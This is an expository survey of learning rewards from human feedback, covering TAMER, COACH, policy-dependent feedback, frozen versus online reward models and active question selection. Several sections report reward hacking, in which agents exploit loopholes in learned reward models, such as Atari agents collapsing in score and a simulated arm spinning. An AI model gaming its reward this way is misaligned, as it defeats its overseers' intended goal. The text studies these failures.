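TAMER's model in these experiments was a weighted sum of features chosen by a programmer, which is too simple for an agent that works from raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network. Fifteen minutes of button presses is far too little feedback to train a large network from scratch, so they first trained the part that processes images, without any human feedback. That part learned to compress pairs of screens, recorded while an agent played at random, into 100 numbers from which a second network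 could redraw them. Only the small remaining part had to learn from the trainer. The system also stored every signal and trained on stored signals again every ten steps, so each was used many times.

Nine people each trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. They first played two games and practised giving feedback for ten minutes. Each then trained a fresh agent for fifteen minutes, giving on the order of 1,000 signals. After seven minutes, the agents' average score was higher than their trainers' average. After fifteen, it was also higher than a professional game tester's. Six of the nine agents outscored their own trainers. Well-known deep reinforcement learning methods had reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even after days of training. TAMER with its original simple model learned nothing useful from the same screens.

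Bowling suits the method because a person can see at once whether a throw was well aimed, while the score gives little information until the pins fall. Warnell and colleagues tested only this game because sessions with people are hard to arrange.

They compared two assumptions about how long trainers take to react. The first was Knox and Stone's example of a delay curve, in which most reactions come within about a second. The second was that a reaction is equally likely at any time up to four seconds after the action. Eight people trained agents under the first assumption, and those agents did worse than agents trained under the second. The trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw, so the right setting depends on the task as well as on human reflexes.

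Warnell and colleagues contrast their method with that of Christiano and colleagues, which needs on the order of 10 million steps in a simulator. Fifteen minutes of Bowling at about 20 steps a second is only 18,000 steps, which a laptop can handle. But the trainer watches every step, so the agent can't run faster than a person can follow. With queries, a person sees only a small sample of what the agent does. Live feedback therefore makes sense when the agent's experience is hard to collect, as it is on a physical robot, and queries make sense when experience is easy to collect and the person's time is limited.

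### Why the same action gets a different answer later

TAMER assumes that the trainer has a fixed rule for which actions deserve approval. Knox and Stone already suspected that the trainer's feedback was a "moving target", since people probably expect more as the agent improves, but they had not tested the idea.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used a virtual dog to test whether people's feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to teach the dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. After each step the worker moved a slider between −50, for punishment, and 50, for reward. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the third and last walk it always took the same route, which avoided the green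 squares but was longer than necessary. The first two walks differed between groups. One group saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, another saw it take the same long route, and a third saw it take the best route.

The first step of the last walk was identical for everybody. Its median score was 24 among workers who had seen the bad walks, −23.5 among those who had seen the long route, and −18 among those who had seen the best route. The workers all had the same goal, so the difference came from what they thought the dog usually did. Feedback of this kind is called *policy-dependent*.

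MacGlashan and colleagues explain it with the *advantage function*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is what it can expect if it follows that policy throughout. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than what the agent would normally do. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = 1 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best, the same action has an advantage of about 2 − 3 = −1 and deserves criticism. The best action now has an advantage of about zero, which would explain why trainers in many experiments gave less and less feedback as the agent learned. Fatigue could also explain the decline, but not why the workers' scores changed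 sign.

The advantage function matches the dog experiment only loosely. Under it, workers who had already seen the long route should have scored it near zero, since it was no better or worse than before, but they gave it a clearly negative score. The experiment is stronger evidence that people's answers depend on the current policy than that the advantage function is the right formula.

MacGlashan and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It has no model of the trainer. COACH changes the policy to make recent actions more probable when the person approves and less probable when the person disapproves. Ordinary policy-gradient methods do the same with an estimate of the advantage, which COACH replaces with the person's signal. To allow for reaction time, it applies each signal to what the agent did about 0.2 seconds earlier and,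 with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. If the person gives no feedback, the policy stays the same.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. Trained with TAMER, the robot learned only the three simplest and tended to forget earlier lessons. To show why, the researchers first gave the TAMER robot many quick rewards for standing still in front of a ball, then taught it to drive towards a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stood still, but after the trainer gave it one reward, it drove off. TAMER had learned to predict a large amount of approval for standing still, so a single small reward fell short of that prediction and lowered it below the one for driving. Under COACH, any reward makes the rewarded action more likely.

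COACH isn't always better than TAMER. In a small grid world, MacGlashan and colleagues simulated trainers who gave feedback in different ways. When the trainer's feedback followed the advantage function, COACH did best, and 29 percent of TAMER's runs had not improved after 100 attempts. When the trainer marked each move as right or wrong, whatever the agent's current policy, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later found that COACH can settle on poor behaviour under several kinds of feedback, including feedback that follows the advantage function. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for every kind of feedback they studied.

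### Whether old answers can be used again

If the current policy influences the teacher's answers, an approval from the first minute of training may be wrong by the tenth, even though the teacher's goal hasn't changed. Methods that store answers and train on them again, as Deep TAMER does, may therefore learn from outdated answers.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to neural networks. It stored past feedback and weighted each signal by the probability that the current policy takes the action, divided by the probability at the time of the signal. If the agent turned left with probability 0.6 when the trainer approved, and now does so with probability 0.2, the signal counts for a third. This corrects for how often the action now occurs, but it can't change an approval into a disapproval, and the dog experiment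 showed that a trainer's feedback can change in that way.

Two of the researchers tested their method in the video game Minecraft by training agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Training took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. Training on old feedback sometimes made the patrolling agent cut across the room, but it almost always recovered after a few more updates. Agents trained with Deep TAMER sometimes forgot what they had learned and never recovered. Because both trainers knew the algorithm, the experiment doesn't show how well a newcomer would do.

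*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) looked for the same effect in a larger dataset, collected for an earlier method, *GUIDE* (2024). Fifty people had scored agents continuously as they watched them play three games for five or ten minutes. Ji and Chen found that clips that looked alike often had very different scores. They suggest that people reward any sign of trying early on and later expect results. Careless scoring could also produce this scatter, and the plots don't separate the two explanations. The scatter was less obvious in Bowling than in the two games that involve searching, which may help explain why Deep TAMER could reuse its Bowling feedback without trouble.

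Their remedy was to turn scores into comparisons. If a score is the quality of the behaviour minus the person's standard at that moment, then for two clips that the person scored at about the same time

(q₁ − b) − (q₂ − b) = q₁ − q₂

and the standard b cancels. Ji and Chen took ten consecutive scores at a time, which cover five seconds, and formed all 45 possible pairs. They counted a pair as a tie if the scores differed by less than 5 percent of the whole range. A reward model fitted to these pairs then trained the agent after the person had left. Where the original feedback was of good quality, this worked better than a model fitted to the scores themselves.

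Comparisons should stay valid longer than scores because the two clips in a query are on the screen together. They can still go out of date if the person's order of preference changes. Early in training, a person might prefer a wild attempt at a backflip to standing still, then prefer standing still once the robot can nearly do the flip.

### A queue, an archive and a thumb

A contractor who works through a queue of clips meets all five conditions. The contractor doesn't have to work while the policy is running, as long as answers keep coming back during training. Written instructions keep different contractors to the same goal.

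Suppose a researcher asks someone to rank a set of recordings once, before any training. This person is answering a request, has a single goal throughout, and may be just as careful. But the learning system had no part in choosing the recordings, and nobody is there to judge the policy when it starts doing something the recordings don't show.

A user who clicks a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply is often reacting to something written minutes ago, but the user chooses whether to comment and does so on whatever reply is on the screen. The version of the chatbot that wrote the reply has usually finished training, so the click can only help a later version. Different users also want different things.

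| Teacher | Answers on request | Learning system picks the items | While the policy is changing | Soon enough to matter | Same goal throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor with a queue of clips | yes | yes | yes | yes, within seconds | yes |
| Synthetic teacher | yes | yes | yes | yes, at once | yes |
| Live trainer with buttons (TAMER, Deep TAMER, COACH) | no | no | yes | yes, if the system allows for the delay | yes, though standards shift |
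| Person who ranks recordings once | yes | no | no | yes, before training starts | yes |
| User who clicks a thumb | no | no | rarely | only for a later version | no, it varies by user |

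## The argument that the teacher must be there during training

Someone who ranks a set of recordings once, before training starts, is much easier to arrange than someone who has to answer while the policy trains. The usual view since 2017 is that such a person isn't enough. *SPLC* (2026), which trains robots to move through crowds, still describes online learning from preferences as a method that "requires continuously querying humans for preference feedback during training". The reasoning behind this view has four premises:

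1. A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips it has answers about.
2. Training takes the policy to other behaviour.
3. Training favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that it overrates.
4. Only fresh answers about that behaviour can correct the scores.

If all four premises are true, someone has to answer questions while the policy trains. Two well-known experiments support this conclusion, but each premise has exceptions.

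### Asking every question at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested the conclusion directly by running their algorithm with one change, collecting all the answers at the beginning of training instead of spreading them out. Each robot task still had 700 answers, and each Atari game had 5,000 instead of 5,500.

The agents did poorly. The researchers think this is because the policy encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to the early clips captures only part of the true reward. Maximising that part can produce bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

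The early clips probably explain this. An untrained Pong agent misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so its clips differ mainly in whether it loses one. A reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but they contain little information about winning. A model that learned only this would not penalize an endless rally.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback in general "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because all the answers collected in advance were about the play of an untrained agent. It doesn't show what would happen if the same number of answers, also collected in advance, covered bad, mediocre and good play.

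### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested the reward model under more favorable conditions. Their agents learned nine Atari games from an expert's recorded play and 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them made at the start and the rest spread over 50 million steps. For each game, the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This reward model had been trained on comparisons from every stage of the first agent's progress. The new agent's task was also easier in one respect, because its rewards didn't change during training.

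The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with online feedback in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned reward for its play kept rising while its game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

According to Ibarz and colleagues, online feedback closes such loopholes. Once an exploit makes up a noticeable share of the agent's behaviour, it appears in the clips, the annotator prefers other clips, and the next fit of the reward model lowers its score. They compare this to adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs designed to fool it. In their online runs, the predicted reward sometimes rose while the game score fell, especially when some of the annotator's answers were wrong, but only temporarily. They found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback.

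The teacher did not have to be there continuously. Even in the online runs, the reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time. When contractors gave the answers, new ones arrived about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. The teacher only has to return before the policy comes to depend on an exploit.

In six of the nine games, scores didn't drop much when the reward model was frozen. Ibarz and colleagues had added the other three because they are hard to explore. In two of these, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none. The synthetic teacher labels these pairs as ties, so the reward model gets fewer informative answers. The learned rewards were also imprecisely timed, matching the game's rewards better over 1,000 steps than over 25. Ibarz and colleagues write that an agent can exploit badly timed rewards in some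 games. For example, if the reward model also rewards the moments just before a point, an agent might collect that reward repeatedly without ever scoring.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the same kind of failure in the simulated robot Half-Cheetah. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of questions, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. With more training, the first agent ran better, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model ran worse.

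One possible reason is that most of the clips in an 8-million-step run showed a robot that already ran well. The reward model was therefore trained on few answers about the stages between flailing and running, which every new agent has to pass through. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and they did not find the same trend in a small grid world. If it is right, online feedback produces a reward model suited to the path of one agent. They argue that such a method learns a policy with the help of a reward model, and that it shouldn't count as learning a reward function. Anyone who later wants to train a more capable agent on the same goal may need the teacher again.

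### Fresh answers or a human being

A synthetic teacher, which is a program, gave all the answers in Christiano and colleagues' experiment. McKinney and colleagues also used a program. Ibarz and colleagues do not state which answers trained their frozen reward models, but the answers almost certainly came from a program too. They took each model from the "best seed", meaning the most successful of several runs, and only the setups with the synthetic teacher had several runs. They ran each of those three times and each setup with contractors once.

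These experiments therefore compare a program's fresh answers with the same program's old ones. They are good evidence that timing matters, since the quality of the answers was the same in both conditions, but they don't show that the answers have to come from a human. Ibarz and colleagues nevertheless credit "keeping a human in the training loop" with preventing reward hacking. They trained agents on contractors' answers, but they report no frozen run to compare with those agents.

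A human teacher might help more or less than the program, which judges every new trick correctly by the game's score. A person could miss a trick in a clip of under two seconds, but could also notice something wrong that the score leaves out. An AI model that judges clips would be another source of fresh answers, as long as its judgements are reliable for behaviour nobody expected.

### Scores for unfamiliar behaviour

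A reward model can be accurate on the data it has and badly wrong elsewhere. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks: touching a target with an arm (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program made all the comparisons before policy training began. The researchers tested each reward model on pairs from recordings it had not seen, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

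| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning algorithm did not cause the poor performance. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 on that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. On the true reward, the policy trained on the learned reward scored −42.7, while the policy trained on the true reward scored −5.6.

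The Reacher arm had learned to fold up and spin. In the recordings, fast joint movement went with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The arm spun far faster than any movement in the recordings, which made the bonus large.

The feeding robot's mistake can be reconstructed with one variable, x, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is positive in front of the face and negative behind it. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approaches from the front. On those recordings, the rule "smaller x is better" fits the answers as well as the correct rule, "smaller distance from zero is better". But the wrong rule gives a higher score at x = −20 centimetres than at the mouth itself, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

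Testing on held-out pairs could not reveal this, because they came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs. Small improvements in accuracy did not help either. Some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse policies than models trained on less data with 98.5 percent accuracy.

But reward models can also extrapolate well, as those of Brown and colleagues did from rankings of poor demonstrations. A reward model extends whatever pattern fits the answers it was trained on, and some patterns continue beyond the data. If the robot that gets further to the right is better in every recorded clip, a robot that runs faster than any in the clips is probably better still. The spoon's pattern, however, reverses at the mouth, where the recordings stop. So a reward model can be reliable beyond its data, but its accuracy on familiar clips doesn't show whether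 it will be.

### Why training finds the errors

Training a policy favours behaviour that the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that scores highly because the model overestimates its reward. Errors in the reward model therefore do more harm than they would if the policy's behaviour did not depend on the scores.

Suppose a reward model correctly gives one familiar, good behaviour a score of 2. There are also 100 unfamiliar behaviours, all truly worth 0, which the model scores with random errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those 100 scores will be about 2.5 on average, so a policy that searches them all will usually abandon the good behaviour for a worthless one. If it tries only 10 of them, the highest score will be about 1.5 on average, and the policy will usually keep the good behaviour. The more thorough search therefore gives a worse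 result with the same reward model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, compares this problem to adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst uses results from a dataset to choose the next analysis to run on it. The review identifies the central tension as estimating an objective from data and then optimising it.

Averaging several reward models can reduce the errors without any new answers. McKinney and colleagues tried this in a grid world with two rooms joined by a doorway, where an agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent rarely went into the outer room, so the reward model had few answers about that room, and a single network sometimes gave squares there a high score by accident. Some new agents trained on a single network did much better than the first agent, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Every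 new agent trained on the average of five networks did at least as well as the first.

In the earlier example, averaging five networks with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to about 0.45. The highest of the 100 scores would then fall from 2.5 to about 1.1, below the good behaviour's 2. But the errors aren't always independent. Five networks fitted to the feeding robot's recordings could all extend the same wrong rule behind the person's head. Averaging also didn't prevent the failure in Pong, where Christiano and colleagues already used the average of three networks as their reward model.

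Another idea is to penalise the policy for departing from familiar behaviour. When Tien and colleagues tried this, performance became even worse. They think the penalty gave the agent one more thing to exploit, but they still expect that another form of penalty could work.

### What fresh answers can and cannot correct

In the Atari games, fresh answers from the teacher were enough to stop exploits from lasting, but they can't help when the reward model doesn't observe what the answers are about. Tien and colleagues trained a version of the feeding robot's reward model that had no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded in 4 percent of attempts, compared with 97 percent when the reward model observed everything. A teacher who objects to the spills doesn't help much, since this reward model can't distinguish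 a full spoon from an empty one. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded in 99 percent of attempts, so only the reward model needed the missing information. Tien and colleagues expect that querying the teacher during training would ease some of the other failures, but they regard missing information in the reward model as an open problem.

New information also has to come from a source that the exploit doesn't fool. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a case where updating the reward model would do harm. The reward model learned from rewards the agent received, without any comparisons or people. Those rewards later included a bonus for unwanted behaviour, and a reward model that kept learning would have fitted the bonus.

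The researchers therefore froze the reward model after an early phase of training and kept training the policy. This was enough when the early data already captured the true reward, but when they didn't, as in a small test environment called Absent Supervisor, the agent hacked the frozen reward.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected new answers about the latest language model's outputs over four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of people. This reduced reward hacking, but a small amount remained.

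### Exploring first and asking afterwards

The argument also assumes that training will lead the policy to behaviour the teacher hasn't judged. Whether it does depends on how much the teacher has already judged. If the judged clips cover everything a policy could do, training can't produce such behaviour.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, turned this idea into a theorem. Each attempt at their task has H steps, and each action in each situation is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). The teacher looks at one situation and one action and answers "good" or "bad", sometimes wrongly. Their method has two phases.

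In the exploration phase, the agent receives no reward for the task. Instead, it receives a bonus for trying actions in situations it has rarely met. The program records everything the agent does, and nobody has to answer questions during this phase.

In the question phase, the program selects situation-action pairs from the record. It starts with a family F of functions, each of which gives the probability that the teacher will answer "good" about any pair z. To pick the next question, it looks at the functions in F that nearly agree on all the pairs selected so far, and finds the pair on which two of them differ most:

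b(z) = max |f(z) − f′(z)|

Here f and f′ range over those functions. A large b(z) means that answers to the questions already on the list would not settle the answer about z. Calculating b(z) requires the selected pairs but not the teacher's answers, so the program can choose all its questions in advance and send them in one batch. Once the teacher has answered, the program fits a function from F to the answers and sets the reward to 1 wherever the fitted probability of "good" is above one half. It then computes a policy from the recorded experience and the learned reward, without further exploration or questions.

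The theorem needs three assumptions. The first is that the family F contains the function that describes the teacher's answers. The second is that the teacher beats chance on every pair by more than a margin Δ, which is about 0.3 for a teacher who is right at least 80 percent of the time. The third is that the environment either has a limited number of situations, which the program can list in a table, or has a known set of non-negative features that linearly predict what happens next.

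Under these assumptions, the policy is very likely to come within any chosen distance ε of the best possible total reward, and the number of questions is at most

Õ(H × dim(F)² / Δ²)

The symbol Õ means "up to constant and logarithmic factors", and dim(F) measures how complicated the family is. For functions built on a weighted sum of d features, dim(F) is at most proportional to d, so doubling the number of features means about four times as many questions. The learner needs to ask about nine times as many questions if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, with a Δ of 0.1, than if the teacher is right 80 percent of the time.

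The bound on the number of questions does not depend on the distance ε. Each recorded pair is either good or bad, so with enough answers the learned reward is very likely to be exactly right on all of them. A better policy then requires more exploration but no more questions. In the table version, the number of exploratory attempts grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε².

Kong and Yang also ran a small simulation in which the margin was only 0.05. Their method needed about 150 questions and 2,000 steps in the environment to get within 0.01 of the best policy.

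The theorem is consistent with the claim that a reward model needs answers about similar behaviour, because broad enough exploration meets that need in advance. The teacher still answers questions about items the program picks, but can leave before policy training starts.

The difficulty is exploration, because a program can visit every square of a grid many times but not every screen of an Atari game. Ibarz and colleagues made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye without an expert's recordings, and they name poor coverage as one of the two main problems of learning from preferences. The complexity measure is another obstacle. Kong and Yang list linear functions, generalised linear functions and polynomials of limited degree as families for which it stays bounded, but they don't list the neural networks used as reward models for Atari. They leave tests on large problems to future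 work.

In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for comparisons between whole trajectories. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their program first learns how the environment behaves, then looks for pairs of policies whose average features differ in ways that earlier pairs have not covered, and records one trajectory from each policy. People compare the two trajectories in each pair, all in a single batch. The program then fits the weights and trains a policy on the learned reward. Zhan and colleagues write that this removes the need for "constantly keeping human in the training loop". Earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees alternated between collecting trajectories and asking about them, so people had to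 wait while the agent acted.

Here the number of comparisons does depend on ε, the permitted distance from the best policy. It grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many comparisons. Rewards in this setting can be any number, and a better policy depends on finer differences between them. The bound also grows exponentially with the largest total reward an attempt can earn. When one attempt earns much more than the other, the choice between them is nearly certain, so it contains little information about the size of the gap. The complexity of the environment affects the amount of exploration but not the number of comparisons.

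*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) presents an algorithm that collects pairs of trajectories in batches and uses experimental design to choose the most informative pairs to ask about. Several people can work through a batch at the same time. In experiments, the method was competitive with learning from the true reward and needed few comparisons.

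## Choosing which question to ask

When a person picks the better of two clips, their answer contains at most one *bit* of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. Twenty perfect answers could identify one reward function among a million, because each would halve the number of candidates. Real answers contain much less information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person provides a few hundred bits per hour, which is one reason they added recordings of an expert playing.

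How much an answer can contain depends on how predictable it was. If the reward model gives a probability p that the person will choose the first clip, the information in the answer is at most the *entropy*

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the teacher's answer is 1 bit when the probability p that they prefer the first clip is 0.5, but only 0.29 bits when p is 0.95. Clips drawn at random often make predictable pairs, so a system that chooses its questions can in principle learn more from the same amount of feedback. Some answers are unpredictable but worthless, and the rules for choosing questions differ mainly in how they treat that case.

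### Three ways to score a question

Suppose a robot carries plates across a kitchen, and its program assigns equal probability to two reward functions. *Haste* mostly rewards speed, and *care* mostly rewards keeping clear of obstacles. For any pair of clips, each reward function gives a probability, through the Bradley–Terry formula, that the person will choose the first clip. The table compares three pairs under three scoring rules.

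| Pair of clips | Probability under haste | Probability under care | Variance | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and close to the table, or slow and well clear of it | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| Two trips at almost the same speed and distance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A plate delivered, or a plate dropped | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Christiano and colleagues used the variance, a rule usually known as *ensemble disagreement*. They sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and had each of their three reward networks predict the person's choice. They then sent the person the pairs on which the predictions p₁, p₂ and p₃ varied most around their average p̄:

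variance = [ (p₁ − p̄)² + (p₂ − p̄)² + (p₃ − p̄)² ] / 3

In the kitchen example, haste and care correspond to the networks. Their predictions differ only for the fast and slow trips, so the program asks about those.

The variance of two predictions depends only on the gap between them. Predictions of 0.50 and 0.70 have the same variance as predictions of 0.79 and 0.99, but an answer gives about three times as much information with the second pair. If the person goes against a prediction of 0.99, the reward function behind it is almost certainly wrong.

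*Volume removal* comes from Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They worked on autonomous driving, with a reward that is a weighted sum of features of a trajectory, such as speed or distance to other cars. The program keeps a weight of belief for every candidate reward function. After each answer it multiplies each belief by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer, so the total shrinks, and the shrinkage is the volume removed. For a question with two options, the expected shrinkage works out at

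volume removed = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

In simulated driving, the program learned the right reward sooner when it composed its questions by this rule than when it did not choose them actively.

The formula contains only the average prediction, so any question with an average of 0.5 gets the highest possible score. The two almost identical trips therefore score as high as the fast and slow ones. Either answer about them halves the program's belief in haste and its belief in care, so the two remain equal. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question showing the same trajectory twice is always among the best possible under volume removal. They argue that the method works in practice because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on another one that happens to be more useful.

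They proposed *information gain* instead, the expected drop in the program's uncertainty about the reward function. For equally likely candidates it is

information gain = h(p̄) − average of h(p₁), h(p₂), …

The term h(p̄) is the program's uncertainty about what the person will say. The average that follows is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the person's reward function, because people don't always pick the clip that scores higher. For the fast and slow trips, the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, and one answer moves the odds between haste and care from even to 19 to 1. For the almost identical trips, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

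### Questions that people can answer

A question with no information gain is often hard for the person to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose user might prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second splits this range in half, but the user can't see the difference, so the answer is close to a coin toss. Subtracting the person's own uncertainty about the answer steers the program away from such questions, so it doesn't need a separate rule to favour easy ones.

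Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, choosing each question from 500,000 prepared pairs. Information gain found the true reward weights faster on all four, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. The researchers then asked people 15 questions from each rule, in random order. Fifteen people answered questions for a driving task and a ball-tossing task, and 12 did so for a real robot arm. People rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the driving and tossing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

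Both rules look only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable. In 2019 the researchers offered a proof that choosing one question at a time by information gain comes close to the best sequence. In 2021 they wrote that there is no such guarantee, because the property the proof needs may not hold when later questions depend on earlier answers.

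### Answers that would change what the robot does

Information gain counts every bit about the reward function equally, including bits that make no difference to the policy. Suppose the robot can take a short route past the table or a long route round it. Under haste the short route is worth 10 and the long one 0, and under care the values are reversed. Before the robot asks a question, either route is worth 5 on average. An answer about the fast and slow trips lets it choose the better route with probability 0.95. Its choice is then worth 9.5 on average, so the question is worth 4.5. If the short route were better under both reward functions, the answer would still contain 0.71 bits, but the robot would take the short route whatever the person said, so the question would be worth nothing.

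This measure is the *expected value of information*. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), which concerns systems that recommend items to users, defines it in essence as

value of a question = average, over the possible answers, of the best expected total after hearing the answer − best expected total now

Christiano and colleagues said that the ideal rule is to choose questions by their expected value of information, but they left this to future work. Computing that value exactly requires finding the best policy under the updated reward model for every possible answer. For a game or a robot, that means training a new policy for each answer to each candidate question.

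In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the program considers only a small set of candidate policies, each of which could be the best given the answers so far. It picks the two policies whose difference in expected total reward is most uncertain, then asks the question that would reveal most about that difference. To save computing, it updates the candidate policies only at intervals, starting from the previous ones. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the robot asks only about pairs of actions it could take in its present situation. It calculates the value of each question by treating its learned estimates of long-term reward as correct.

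### Chosen questions against random ones

The simplest alternative is to pick the pairs at random, which has been hard to beat when the reward model is a neural network. Christiano and colleagues call their disagreement rule "a crude approximation", and some tasks went better when they replaced it with random choice. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues tried the same rule on Atari games. It did not improve on random choice and slowed down reward model updates, so they went back to choosing clips at random.

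Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) got a different result in *B-Pref*, a benchmark that uses synthetic teachers, when they trained Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, to walk. Choosing questions by disagreement between networks worked better than choosing at random, and so did the simpler rule of asking about pairs for which one network's prediction is closest to 0.5. Trying to cover as many different kinds of clips as possible did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

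The successful rules also drew more ties from the synthetic teacher, which in one test declared two clips equal whenever their true totals were close. A tie is informative when the networks expected a clear winner, even though the almost identical kitchen trips taught the program nothing. If one network gives the first clip a 0.95 probability of being better and another gives it 0.05, an answer of "equally good" corrects both. Lee and colleagues likewise attribute the success to questions about which the reward model was very uncertain, but they stress that the effect of such design choices varies from task to task.

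The timing of the questions made less difference. Lee and colleagues compared asking at an even rate with asking more at the beginning, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and with asking more towards the end. With the same total number of questions, neither uneven schedule gave a big gain in most of the environments.

*LEMUR* (2026), which introduces a method for learning from teachers with conflicting preferences, again found only a modest benefit from choosing questions by uncertainty. The researchers picked the most uncertain pairs of clips from a pool ten times as large as they needed, but random choice recovered most of the achievable reward without the extra computing. The amount of behaviour shown in each question mattered more than the choice of clips.

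One explanation for the mixed results is that a neural network's uncertainty is hard to measure. Several networks can share a mistake, and they can disagree for reasons that have little to do with the task. Asking about random clips also wastes fewer questions than one might expect, as long as the clips come from the current policy.

The clearest gains have come on tasks with only a few unknowns. When the reward is a weighted sum of four features, a program can accurately track which weights remain possible. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) extended information gain to curved reward functions by using a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty at every point. Chosen questions beat random ones in both simulations, but the method needs a small number of features. They warn that neural networks have so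 many parameters that choosing questions can become impractical or lose its benefit.

Choosing a question also takes time. In a study by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues that generated questions by volume removal, people waited about 45 seconds for each new question, and several complained. A contractor judging randomly chosen Atari clips could have answered about ten questions in that time.

### Aiming questions at what the teacher neglected

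A program can also choose better questions if it starts with a demonstration, which gives it some idea of what it doesn't know. In simulations by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, a robot learned the reward weights as well from one demonstration and 10 questions as from 20 to 35 questions alone. They also proved that demonstrations should come first when the program chooses questions by information gain, because it can then use what they show to decide what to ask.

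Demonstrations can also mislead. A person who guides a robot arm carrying coffee may keep the cup upright but forget how close it passes to someone's head. The robot could then conclude that distance from people doesn't matter, and have to use its first questions to correct the mistake. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use a method from their earlier work to detect which features the person attended to, based on how much each one varies across the demonstrations. A language model, given a description of the task, estimates which features are irrelevant.

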